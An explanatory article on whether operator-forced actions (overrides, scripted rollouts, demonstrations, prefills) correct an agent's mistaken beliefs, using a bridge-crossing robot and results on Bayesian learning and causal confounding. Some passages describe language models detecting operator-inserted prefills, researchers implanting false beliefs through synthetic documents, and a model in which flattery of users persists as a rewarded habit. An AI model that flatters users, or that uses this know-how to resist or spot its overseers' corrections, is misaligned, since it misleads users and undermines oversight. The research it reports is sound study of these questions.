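# Can operator-forced actions during training correct an agent's mistaken beliefs?

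## What is a forced action, and which beliefs could it change?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, picks an action, and then observes what happens. Examples include a robot arm, a program that trades shares, and a language model that writes and runs code. An agent that learns by trial and error usually learns about consequences from actions it picked itself. A forced action is one that the agent carries out but that someone or something else selected. Engineers often force actions, mostly to prevent damage or to get training started. It is much less clear whether a forced action makes the agent's beliefs about the world more accurate or only gives it a new habit.

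Suppose a delivery robot works beside a river with a sound footbridge across it. The robot expects the planks to be rotten, so it never crosses and drives the long way round, but its operator can make it cross.

### The loop between agent and world

At each step, the robot's camera supplies an observation (bridge ahead), the robot acts (turns left), and an outcome follows (a stretch of road, which the camera picks up as the next observation). The agent's policy is the rule that leads from observations to actions. Near the river, the robot's policy is to turn left when it sees a bridge ahead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, writes a policy as a = π(z), where the policy π takes the agent's internal state z, a running summary of what the agent has observed and done, and returns an action a. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error so that the agent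 collects more reward, a number that scores how well it is doing.

The robot's world model is its set of predictions about what will follow each action, including the false prediction that the bridge's planks will give way under its wheels. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term loosely defined, with meanings that range from simple predictors of dynamics to systems that generate future observations and actions together. A broad reading is more useful for the bridge example because many agents store no explicit model. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the model as an optional part of a reinforcement learner, and "model-free" methods try to learn a good policy directly.

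A model-free agent can have beliefs about a bridge if it is general enough. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that one could reconstruct an accurate model of the environment from the policy of any agent that can reach a wide enough range of simple goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random, though the reconstructed model is less accurate. These theorems barely apply to a robot that knows only one delivery round, and for such a robot there may be no real difference between thinking the bridge is rotten and just turning left at that point.

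Many agents also have a value function, an estimate of the total future reward that follows an action in a given state. Most versions discount later rewards slightly. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at 15 steps away and 0.84 at 17, and a shortcut has a slightly higher value than a detour. The robot's value for driving onto the bridge is very low, but an expected collapse, toll or fine would each produce that same low value. So the value can rise without anyone being able to tell which belief about the bridge changed, if any did.

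On-policy data are experience generated by the learner's current policy, such as the robot's log of today's trips by road. Off-policy data are experience from any other source, such as another robot, a person, or the same robot under last year's policy. Off-policy learning methods can use all of these, and usually draw them from a store of past experience called a replay buffer. A forced crossing is off-policy because the robot's own policy would never have produced it.

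Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The agent starts with a probability for a hypothesis h, observes evidence e, and computes

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e).

Evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more likely. A slot machine makes a small example. If a player starts out regarding every win rate as equally likely, the estimated chance of a win is (wins + 1) / (plays + 2), which is one half before the first play and two thirds after a single win. If the player holds separate beliefs about a second machine, those plays leave them exactly where they were, and the robot's road trips are about as uninformative on the subject of planks. An agent that gives an observation less weight than its content warrants, say because it did not choose the action, is discounting the evidence. (Discounting future reward, as a value function does, is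 a different thing with the same name.)

### Four ways to force an action

An override replaces the action the agent had selected at that moment. For example, a robot starts to turn left, but the operator grabs the remote control and steers it straight on. In HIL-SERL, the robot-arm system of *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person watches the arm during training and can take over with a 3D mouse for a number of steps, during which the arm carries out the person's actions instead of the policy's. A program can also perform the override. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second program, which learns alongside the robot's policy, controls when to take over, what corrective action to take and when to return control. Human takeover remains available as a safety backstop.

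The designer decides whether the agent can tell that its action was forced. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) put a human between the agent and its environment, and the agent gets no explicit signal when the human blocks its move. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) give a general mathematical model in which the probability that an action happens depends on the situation and the agent's policy, and may differ from the probability the policy gave it.

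Systems also differ in how they record overrides. HIL-SERL puts the human's steps into two stores of experience and the policy's steps into only one. The learner samples equally from both stores, so human steps tend to be overrepresented in training. *Res-HIL* (2026) similarly stores human steps twice. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus reward to each step at which a person intervened. A log can also record either the action the agent intended or the one the robot executed, and the choice makes a large difference for some learners.

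In a scripted rollout, the operator fixes the actions of a whole episode in advance, such as driving to the bridge, going forward twenty metres and stopping. The grasping system *QT-Opt* (2018) got its first training data this way. Its script picked a random spot above a table, lowered the open gripper, closed it and lifted. It grasped something 15 to 30 percent of the time, which was enough to provide usable data. Replaying a recorded motion is also a form of scripting, but it can fail once the objects have moved, according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data. The log of a scripted episode normally has the same form as a log of the agent's own behaviour, with observations, actions and outcomes in order. Unless someone adds a label, the agent has no way to know that a script chose the actions. QT-Opt's script ran before there was a trained agent to inform.

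A demonstration is a record of another agent's or a person's actions that serves as training data. It is a forced action only in a loose sense, because the learner does nothing at the time. Training treats the demonstrator's actions as ones the learner should take, or as experience it could have had. If the demonstrator steers the robot's own body by remote control, the log contains commands the robot can execute. If the robot gets a film of a postman walking over the bridge, the log contains no robot actions, so someone has to reconstruct the postman's actions and adapt them to the robot's body. The film is also evidence that the bridge is safe for a postman, but it may not be safe for a heavy robot with wheels. The training program can distinguish demonstrations from other data (HIL-SERL starts with 20 to 30 of them in a separate store), but the arm's policy works from camera images and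 readings from the arm, with no flag for who was in control.

Prefilling applies to language models, which generate a reply piece by piece, with each piece depending on all the text before it. An operator can write the beginning of the reply, or a whole earlier reply, and have the model continue as though it had generated the text itself. For instance, the operator might start the model's turn with a decision to cross the bridge.

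Models can sometimes tell when an operator has inserted text, called a prefill, into their turn. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since surpassed by newer ones, whether this had happened. It flagged between 9 and 35 percent of the prefills that argued against its usual preferences, and it never flagged text it had written itself. With the strongest prompting they tried, it caught 95 percent of the prefills in its reasoning. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found a less direct sign of recognition. After post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, models are markedly more certain of the next word when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's.

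The training record often contains the prefill, but the model isn't trained on it. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the opening of a correct solution from an earlier or different model, then masks that opening so that training adjusts the model only for the words it adds itself. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with coding agents, using steps from the model's own earlier attempts. Those steps are run again in the software environment, so the files and error messages the model then sees are real.

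### A new habit or a new belief

Suppose the operator has forced several crossings, and a week later the robot crosses by itself. The crossing shows what the robot's policy does, but doesn't establish what it believes about the bridge. The robot may have learned that the bridge is safe, or training on the forced episodes may only have made "straight on" more likely at this spot. A robot with only that habit would also drive onto the bridge after a flood had taken half the planks.

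Alternatively, the robot's predictions may have changed, so that its world model now predicts that it will arrive dry on the far bank. The robot may still not cross, either because its policy has not yet been updated to match or because it prefers the road for another reason, such as a charging point. It also may or may not use the new prediction elsewhere, for example to estimate arrival times for a new customer across the river or to pick an escape route when the road floods. The belief has been corrected if the prediction has changed, not merely if the robot crosses, and the correction is more thorough if the robot uses the prediction in new situations.

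The most careful tests of this difference come from language models. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented documents in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They then gave it tasks where the temperature matters only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, and argued with it to test the belief. When they put the false fact in the model's instructions instead, the model used it in its work but often abandoned it when challenged. Beliefs instilled by training on documents held up much better, except those that clashed with basic knowledge. One model trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity applied the law in physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text. So a model can apply a belief in some new situations and still reject it in others. The researchers implanted false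 facts and did not force any actions, so their tests could be used on corrected beliefs, but their results are not direct evidence about overrides.

A robot may be unable to discuss its beliefs, so an observer has to rely mostly on its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive limits on how well anyone can predict an agent's actions in an unfamiliar environment from its past behaviour, even assuming that a world model guides it. Watching the robot cross the same bridge a hundred more times would therefore do little to show whether habit or belief guides it. An observer would learn more from a situation where habit and belief lead to different actions, such as the half-demolished bridge.

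### From a forced crossing to a corrected belief

A forced action can correct a mistaken belief only if four things happen in sequence. The action must produce an informative outcome, the record must correctly describe what the robot did, the learner must train on that record, and what it learns must still apply once the forcing stops.

An outcome is informative when rival hypotheses assign it different probabilities. If the robot drives over the bridge and arrives dry, that is evidence the bridge is sound, because a rotten one would probably have dropped it. Lifting the robot across by crane is uninformative, because it would arrive dry either way. A prefill in which the model "reports" that it crossed and the planks held is no better, since the model has only the operator's word for it. The operator also has to force the action in the right place, and people's habits may work against that.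 Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks and found that they tended to take over after progress had stalled for a while, whereas in earlier models human supervisors reacted to single bad moves. A robot on the long road is still making slow progress, so an operator with ordinary instincts might never send it over the bridge.

If the log records the wrong action for an outcome, the learner can form a false belief even when the outcome is recorded correctly. For example, if the log shows a robot turning left and then standing on the far bank of a river, the learner may conclude that left turns lead across rivers. Abel and colleagues provide a real case, in a grid world with lava pits. When the agent is about to move into the lava, the human sends no move to the environment and gives the agent back its old position with a reward of −200 or worse.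 The agent becomes less likely to try again, as intended. But its log shows that moving towards the lava leaves it where it was, with a large penalty, when the move would actually have taken it into the lava. By design, the protocol improves the agent's behaviour while giving it a wrong prediction of where the move leads.

Training then has to use the right part of the record. A learner that only copies actions learns "straight on" from the log but nothing about planks. A learner with a masked prefill can learn what to do after the decision to cross, but is not directly trained to make that decision. Training can also overshoot, replacing one false estimate with another. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* advises operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these cause the value function to overestimate, particularly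 early in training.

Even if the robot learns well from an accurate record of forced crossings, it could conclude either that the bridge holds or just that it holds when the operator drives. Langlois and Everitt mention a supervisor who keeps an autonomous car from driving off the road during training but is absent after deployment. A policy that had come to rely on the supervisor would then be in trouble. Some encouraging evidence suggests that lessons can carry over. Setlur and colleagues found that training a model only on problems with a supplied opening made it much better at the same problems without one, often by strategies that differed from those in the opening. But that is a gain in mathematical skill, and whether a proof works does not depend on who wrote its first lines. Whether a bridge holds does not depend on who is driving either, but the robot would have to know this to conclude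 that the bridge will hold when the operator isn't driving.

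## Why can a false belief survive while the agent chooses its own actions?

A false belief can survive indefinitely if it leads the agent to avoid the experience that would correct it. Suppose a robot can cross a bridge or take the road. A crossing succeeds with probability 0.9 if the bridge is sound and 0.2 if it is rotten. The bridge is sound, but the robot believes there is only a 0.05 probability of this. It crosses if its predicted chance of success is above 0.5, and otherwise takes the road.

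### The bridge in numbers

The robot's predicted chance of success is an average of the two cases, weighted by its beliefs:

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235.

This is below 0.5, so the robot takes the road. The trip gives it no evidence about the planks, so the 0.05 doesn't change. The next morning the robot does the same calculation and takes the road again. It could go on like this for ten years without making a mistake in its reasoning or seeing anything unexpected on the road.

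Now the operator forces a crossing, and it succeeds. The odds of "sound" against "rotten" started at 1 to 19, and each success multiplies them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

| Successful forced crossings | Probability of "sound" | Predicted success | Robot's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.235 | road |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.33 | road |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.56 | bridge |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.78 | bridge |

After two successes, the robot starts crossing by itself and collecting its own evidence. An operator who gave up after one success would see no change in behaviour, even though the robot's belief had already shifted a lot.

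A failure changes the robot's belief more than a success does. A failed crossing divides the odds by 8, and one crossing in ten fails even on the sound bridge. If the first forced crossing fails, the robot needs four successes in a row before it will cross by choice. Stopping after two forced successes is also risky, because if either of the first two free crossings fails, the robot's predicted success falls below 0.5 again and it returns to the road permanently. The chance of a relapse at some point is about 20 percent after two forced successes and under 2 percent after four.

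### Sellers, games and a machine that never jumped

The same problem arises in pricing. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) considers a seller who chooses from a finite list of prices without knowing how demand depends on price. The seller learns how well a price does only by charging it. Even a seller who follows the best possible policy, including experiments, may never learn the true demand and can settle on the wrong price.

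Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, describe a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is right. The chance that a customer buys at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p under the first and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. At a price of 1, both curves give a chance of one half, so sales at that price don't help the seller tell them apart. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second. But a seller who gives the second curve a probability of two thirds, and who wants the most revenue from the next customer, will charge 1. Neither the belief nor the price then changes, though the price is wrong under both curves. Harrison and colleagues also proved that a seller who sticks to prices at which the curves differ by some minimum amount finds the right one exponentially fast. An operator could therefore help this seller just by forbidding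 prices near 1, without knowing which curve is right.

The seller in this example plans only one customer ahead, and the robot only one trip ahead. A more patient robot might cross once to learn whether the bridge is sound. Say a successful crossing is worth 1, a failed one 0 and a road trip 0.5. The first crossing is then worth 0.265 less than a road trip on average, by the robot's estimate. If the bridge turns out to be sound, the robot gains 0.4 on each later trip, but it considers this only 5 percent likely, so the expected gain is 0.02 a trip. The robot would have to take at least 14 later trips into account for the experiment to be worthwhile, even if a single crossing were enough to show whether the bridge is sound.

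Patience helps, but *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that no finite amount of it is enough in general. The decision makers in the paper are Bayesian, value information and include the truth among their hypotheses. Yet for any discount factor below one, certain false beliefs persist with probability arbitrarily close to one if the decision maker starts close enough to them and is confident enough. In the setting of the companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026), the decision maker never entirely stops varying its actions. But the variation shrinks so fast that the total information it yields is finite, whereas an operator can keep forced variation from shrinking.

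Game theorists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does what is best given its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them, but it may be wrong about moves that nobody makes. Battigalli (1987) and Fudenberg and Levine (1993) introduced the idea independently, according to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026). More false beliefs can persist when feedback is less informative or when players are more averse to risk.

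Undue pessimism about an action is usually harder to correct than undue optimism. In *Self-confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) compare a government that adopts a bad policy because it misjudges how people will respond with players stuck in a self-confirming equilibrium. The government's policy produces evidence of its mistake, but the players may never escape, and Fudenberg and Levine conclude that they need to experiment enough with actions off their usual path. Similarly, a robot that was 95 percent sure a rotten bridge was sound would not need an operator to correct it. Two failed crossings would lower its predicted probability of success to 0.36, and it would then take the road. Optimism can survive, though, when the favoured action is uninformative. In an advertising example from *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*,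 a firm that overestimates the effect of advertising always spends up to its limit, and data from one level of spending can't show how sales change with spending.

Current AI agents show something similar. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes game-playing agents that learn by writing notes to text files. One never recorded how to jump onto platforms, and it never stood on a raised platform in 30 hours of play or in the evaluation afterwards, even though jumping works. Another had wrongly noted that it must build towers by throwing blocks rather than placing them. When the researchers deleted that note, the agent built taller towers. Deleting a false belief corrects it more directly than forcing an action does, but it only works if someone can find and read the belief.

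### Accurate predictions along one path

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem about two observers who start with different beliefs and watch the same endless stream of data. If the second observer gives some probability to everything that the first considers possible, the second's forecasts of the whole future converge to the first's, with probability one according to the first. This might seem to rule out a lasting false belief. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out the proof, which tracks the probability that the first observer gave to the data so far, divided by the probability that the second gave to it. This ratio settles at a finite positive number. As it settles, new data change it less and less, which can only happen if the two observers' forecasts converge.

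If the true process takes the place of the first observer, the theorem implies that a Bayesian agent's forecasts become accurate, provided its prior gives the true environment some probability. But those forecasts concern the data the agent actually gets, which depends on what it does. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, make this point for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and maximises expected reward. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take.

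The bridge robot is an extreme case. Its two hypotheses predict the road trips equally well, so the ratio is 1 from the first day. The robot's forecasts of its own future are already perfect, but it still gives "sound" a probability of 0.05.

A forced crossing adds data that the robot's own policy would not have produced. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a few forced crossings will be enough to correct the belief, because it concerns the limit of infinite data. Two are enough in the example only because they lead the robot to keep crossing by choice.

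### A prior that punishes every departure

The robot's mistake concerns a single action. Leike and Hutter constructed a prior under which AIXI fears every action outside one fixed policy. They start with an ordinary prior ξ, which gives every computable environment some probability, and pick any computable policy π, such as "always take the road". Next they define an environment ν that behaves just as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. From the first departure onwards, ν produces only a blank observation and a reward of 0, forever. The "dogmatic prior" mixes the two:

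ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small number. After rescaling, ν has a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99 percent sure that a departure means zero reward for good. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so departing is worth at most 0.0099 to it, and it will stick to π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Following π never changes the 99 percent, because ν and ξ make identical predictions there.

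If an operator now forces one departure and the agent receives a reward of 0.5, Bayes' rule eliminates ν, which gave that outcome probability zero, and moves all the weight to ξ. One forced step is therefore enough to refute the prior as Leike and Hutter define it. But if a harmless step happens to produce a blank observation and no reward, as ν predicted, the agent becomes even surer of its dogma. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more general version, in which every environment has a twin that punishes departures from π. A single rewarded departure refutes all the twins at once.

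But ξ still contains every computable environment, including some where the penalty starts later. In some of these, the first departure has already made the penalty inevitable, so the agent has no reason to return to π. Only hypotheses where another departure would trigger the penalty could still keep it on π. Suppose the agent's prior probability that the k-th departure is the fatal one is 1/(k(k + 1)). After n harmless departures, it gives the next one a probability of 1/(n + 2) of being fatal. One forced departure lowers this probability from a half to a third, and it takes eight to lower it to a tenth.

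No fixed amount of forcing refutes every dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter's theorem covers any computable policy, including "follow the operator's script for a thousand steps, then take the road forever." An agent that was dogmatic about that policy would complete the scripted rollout without changing its belief, then return to the road. (The belief that the bridge holds only when the operator drives is simpler and has much the same effect.) This objection seems fairly weak in practice, because the prior has to match the script in advance, and Leike and Hutter say their bad priors should count as unnatural.

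### Traps, and a mentor who avoids them

If false beliefs survive for lack of exploration, the agent could explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends this for dogmatic priors and mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as though it were true. About one time in twenty, the bridge robot would pick the hypothesis that the bridge is sound, cross it and find out whether it is.

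That is fine if a failed crossing loses only one delivery. If a failed crossing destroys the robot, the robot is choosing between a guaranteed 0.5 per trip and a 0.235 chance of surviving to earn at most 1 per trip. By its own beliefs, it should never cross, however patient it is.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this conflict is general. If an agent eventually acts optimally in every computable environment it might be in, and the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever, then any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent, with probability one. The agent therefore either gets destroyed or ends up unable to bring about its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues count the second outcome as incapacitation, because it would be a huge loss of ability for an advanced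 agent in the real world.

The proof first shows that an optimal agent must try every course of action infinitely often. Suppose it gave up on one after n attempts. There is a computable environment that has looked identical so far but in which attempt n + 1 leads to maximal reward forever. The agent can't distinguish the two, so it would give up there too and fail to be optimal. But if some course of action carries at least a 1 percent risk of destruction each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.7 percent, and it tends to zero as the attempts continue. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and accepted that he might be missing out.

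Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative in which other people's actions replace exploration. Their agent, Mentee, usually acts on its current beliefs but sometimes requests forced actions by letting a mentor choose for it. Mentee uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the environment in the same way whether it or the mentor chose the action. Who chose affects only its separate beliefs about how the mentor behaves.

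Mentee hands control to its mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Its prior contains finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of handing over tends to zero. In the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20 percent chance of holding an inescapable trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves, and it handed over control on about 7 percent of steps.

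These guarantees cover only the paths that Mentee and its mentor take. If the mentor always uses the road, Mentee may never learn that the bridge is sound. A confident agent also has little reason to ask. The bridge robot, given its beliefs, expects about 0.08 bits of information from one crossing, while an undecided robot would expect 0.40. An operator who overrides the robot at will doesn't have to wait for it to ask.

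The mentor also doesn't make Mentee safe overall, since Mentee could still fall into a trap while acting on its own beliefs. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes a more cautious agent that stays close to what a trusted demonstrator would clearly be willing to do and otherwise asks for help. Such an agent may need continuing human oversight, and it would be slow to discover a good bridge that its demonstrator avoided.

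### Hypotheses with zero probability

Forced experience can overturn a very confident belief. If the robot began with a one in a million chance that the bridge was sound, nine successful crossings in a row would be enough to make it cross by choice. But no number of crossings, chosen or forced, would change a starting probability of exactly zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies that prior by other quantities and the result is always zero.

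A hypothesis also has zero probability if the designer never included it. For example, a robot might consider only two possibilities, that a bridge is rotten, with a 0.2 chance of a successful crossing, or ruined, with a 0.05 chance. If the bridge is actually sound and an operator forces a thousand crossings, about 900 will succeed. The robot will become practically certain that the bridge is rotten, because that is the better of its two explanations, and it will still predict a success rate of 0.2. More generally, QuantEcon shows that when two observers are each certain of something the other rules out, their forecasts can stay as far apart as possible forever, even if they see the same data.

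*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies a related idea to AI systems that flatter their users. In its model, the agent learns from rewards, but its hypotheses don't include the truth. Flattery can persist as a stable habit whenever it is rewarded at least half the time, even if honesty is rewarded more often. Changing the rewards therefore doesn't always correct the agent. Similarly, more crossings alone would not correct the robot with two bad hypotheses. Someone would have to add "sound" to the possibilities it considers before a forced crossing could count as evidence for that possibility.

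## When does an imposed action show what causes what?

Operators usually have reasons for forcing a robot to cross a bridge, and one of the best is that the bridge looks safe that morning. A robot that learns from forced crossings assumes that those reasons had nothing to do with how the crossings would turn out. It can therefore reach a false conclusion about what happens when it crosses, even if every entry in its log is accurate.

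### Seeing an action and setting one

Suppose the bridge is sound, but ice covers it on half of all days. A crossing succeeds with probability 0.9 on a dry day and 0.1 on an icy one. The operator can see the ice, but the robot's camera can't. If the robot crossed on days picked without regard to the ice, it would succeed half the time:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The operator forces crossings only on dry days. After 100 of them, the log contains about 90 successes, and a robot that learns from the log will expect to succeed 90 percent of the time. This estimate is wrong, and a thousand more such crossings would make the robot more certain of it.

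Strictly speaking, 0.9 is the right answer to a different question. It is P(success | cross), the share of successes among recorded crossings. Before setting out by itself, the robot needs to know P(success | do(cross)), the chance of success when something sets the action from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, give general formulas for the two quantities. With a hidden factor u, an action a and an outcome o, they amount to

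P(o | a) = Σ P(o | a, u) · P(u | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | a, u) · P(u),

where each sum runs over the possible values of u. The formulas differ only in how they weight those values. Every forced crossing happened on a dry day, so the first formula gives dry days a weight of 1. The second gives them a weight of one half, because half of all days are dry. The ice is a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the action and its outcome.

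When an operator overrides the robot, the action no longer depends on the robot's own reasons, but it does depend on the operator's, which can also depend on the ice. So a forced action is not always a do(a), even though the operator sets it from outside the robot.

Forced crossings don't mislead the robot if it can see the ice too. On a dry day, a crossing succeeds with probability 0.9 whether the robot, the operator or a script chose it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) states the general rule as P(o | s, a) = P(o | s, do(a)), where s is the full state and has to include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. A chess program sees such a state, but a robot with one camera often doesn't. When an agent sees the full state, any forced action is good evidence about the world, at least for the states in which someone forced it.

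The operator's reasons also determine the direction of the error. Suppose the operator sends the robot over the bridge only when ice has closed the road, and the bridge is icy on those days too. The success rate in the log would be 0.1, and the forced crossings would seem to confirm the robot's earlier pessimistic belief. This error is likely to last longer than the optimistic one, since a pessimistic robot avoids the bridge and so never learns that its belief is wrong.

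### Coin flips and adjustment

The most reliable remedy is to randomise when the action is forced, rather than let the operator choose. If a coin flip each morning decides whether the robot crosses, about half of the forced crossings happen on icy days and the logged success rate is about 0.5. Medical researchers randomise treatments for the same reason. But about half of the forced crossings fail, so an operator whose robot would not survive a fall has good reason to refuse.

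An operator who won't flip coins can still record what led to each decision. The learner can then use a formula known as back-door adjustment:

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | a, z) · P(z),

where z is the recorded condition. The learner works out the success rate separately for each condition, then averages the rates according to how common the conditions are in general. Say the operator forces a crossing on 90 percent of dry days and 10 percent of icy days, and logs the ice.

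| Condition | Days | Forced crossings | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 100 | 90 | 81 | 0.9 |
| Icy | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 200 | 100 | 82 | 0.82 |

The raw success rate is 0.82. The adjusted rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is correct.

The recorded condition z can be something other than the ice. Rezende and colleagues explain that it is enough for z to block every route by which the hidden factor influences the action. Suppose the operator never looks at the bridge and decides purely from a weather report, which is right 80 percent of the time and predicts ice on half of all days. Crossings then succeed 74 percent of the time when the report says "dry" and 26 percent when it says "icy". The average is again 0.5, even though nobody logged the ice. So an operator who wants forced actions to be informative should save whatever was on the screen when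 the person at the controls made the decision, even if it seems unimportant.

Adjustment requires every action to have some chance of happening in every condition. The first operator violates this requirement by never forcing a crossing on ice. The formula uses the success rate of icy crossings, but the log has no icy crossings from which to estimate it. The robot can work out only that the true effect of crossing lies between 0.45 (if icy crossings always fail) and 0.95 (if they always succeed). More data from the same operator would not narrow that range.

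Barely meeting the requirement is not much better than failing to meet it. In the table, the estimate for icy days is based on ten crossings, and one more lucky success among them would raise the adjusted figure from 0.5 to 0.55. The learner could instead weight each crossing more heavily the less likely the operator was to force it. This gives the same answer, but each icy crossing then counts nine times as much as a dry one. Rezende and colleagues warn that such weights make estimates very noisy when the operator's habits differ a lot from the behaviour the learner wants to evaluate.

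### A model that leaves out the bear

An agent can also mislead itself in this way without an operator. In an example from Rezende and colleagues, an agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. The agent sees the bear before it acts. But to save computation, its world model leaves out the bear and predicts the reward from the planned actions alone.

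A sensible agent mostly hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies, so in its experience "visit the forest, then hug" has almost always earned about 1, and its model predicts close to 1 for that plan. The true average for hugging whatever turns up is 0.25. If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, it will choose the forest because of the model's prediction, even though the best behaviour there earns only 0.5 on average. Rezende and colleagues calculated the model's predictions for 500 randomly generated policies and found that the better the agent's past behaviour, the more unrealistic the model becomes. They note that a medical model could similarly learn that leaving hospital makes people healthy.

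Their solution is to give the model a small piece of what the policy knew. This could be the agent's whole internal state, the probabilities it gave to each action, or just the action it intended before a random exploratory step replaced it. The intended action works because it stands in for the bear. When the agent meant to hug and did, it earned 1. When it meant to run but the random step made it hug, it earned −0.5. Each intention occurs half the time, so the adjusted prediction is

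0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

The second number comes from the rare steps on which a random action replaced the one the agent intended. Without those steps, the adjustment would fail for lack of coverage. This also suggests that a log should record both the intended and the executed action where possible.

Rezende and colleagues tested the correction in several simulated environments. In the version of the bear problem where the agent can stay at home, only the uncorrected model failed to find the best plan. In a simplified Pac-Man game, planning with the uncorrected model earned visibly less reward. In a 3D maze where food appears at random on the left or right, the corrected model predicted food at the end of about half its imagined runs, which is the correct rate, while the uncorrected model predicted it too often. These environments are small, and the method protects predictions against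 changes in the agent's policy but not against changes in the world, such as a new kind of bear.

A correct do(a) prediction may also not be enough for a good plan. Hugging blindly is worth 0.25 and running blindly is worth 0, but an agent that looks first can earn 0.5. At the river, crossing every day is worth 0.5, which is no better than the road if a trip by road is worth 0.5, as before. With an ice sensor, the robot could cross on dry days and take the road on icy ones, for an average of 0.7. The operator's biased log would help here, because its 0.9 is correct for dry days.

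### Copying the brake light

A learner can also mistake the reason for a demonstrator's actions. In the simplest kind of imitation, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict what an expert will do from what the network observes, and then does whatever it predicts. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine training such a network to drive a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the driver's braking very well but is useless on the road, where the light stays off until the network itself brakes. An identical network trained with the dashboard masked out learns to watch for pedestrians and drives well.

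More information can make an imitator worse. To test this, de Haan and colleagues took five standard control tasks and added the expert's previous action to the learner's input. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Learners with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as learners without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better but still played worse. Dequan Wang and colleagues had earlier found that, in a realistic driving game, networks given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better but had about twice as many collisions.

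de Haan and colleagues resolved the confusion by making the learner act on its rival explanations. First they trained a single network that could work from any subset of its inputs. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, each of which is a hypothesis about what the expert was responding to. Then they picked a subset, ran the resulting policy for an episode and recorded the total reward. After tens of such episodes on two simple tasks, a car on a hill and a hopping robot, they had identified the correct inputs and closed most of the gap. A rival imitation method needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on the hopping robot. The technique also worked on Pong and one other Atari game, and helped on a third.

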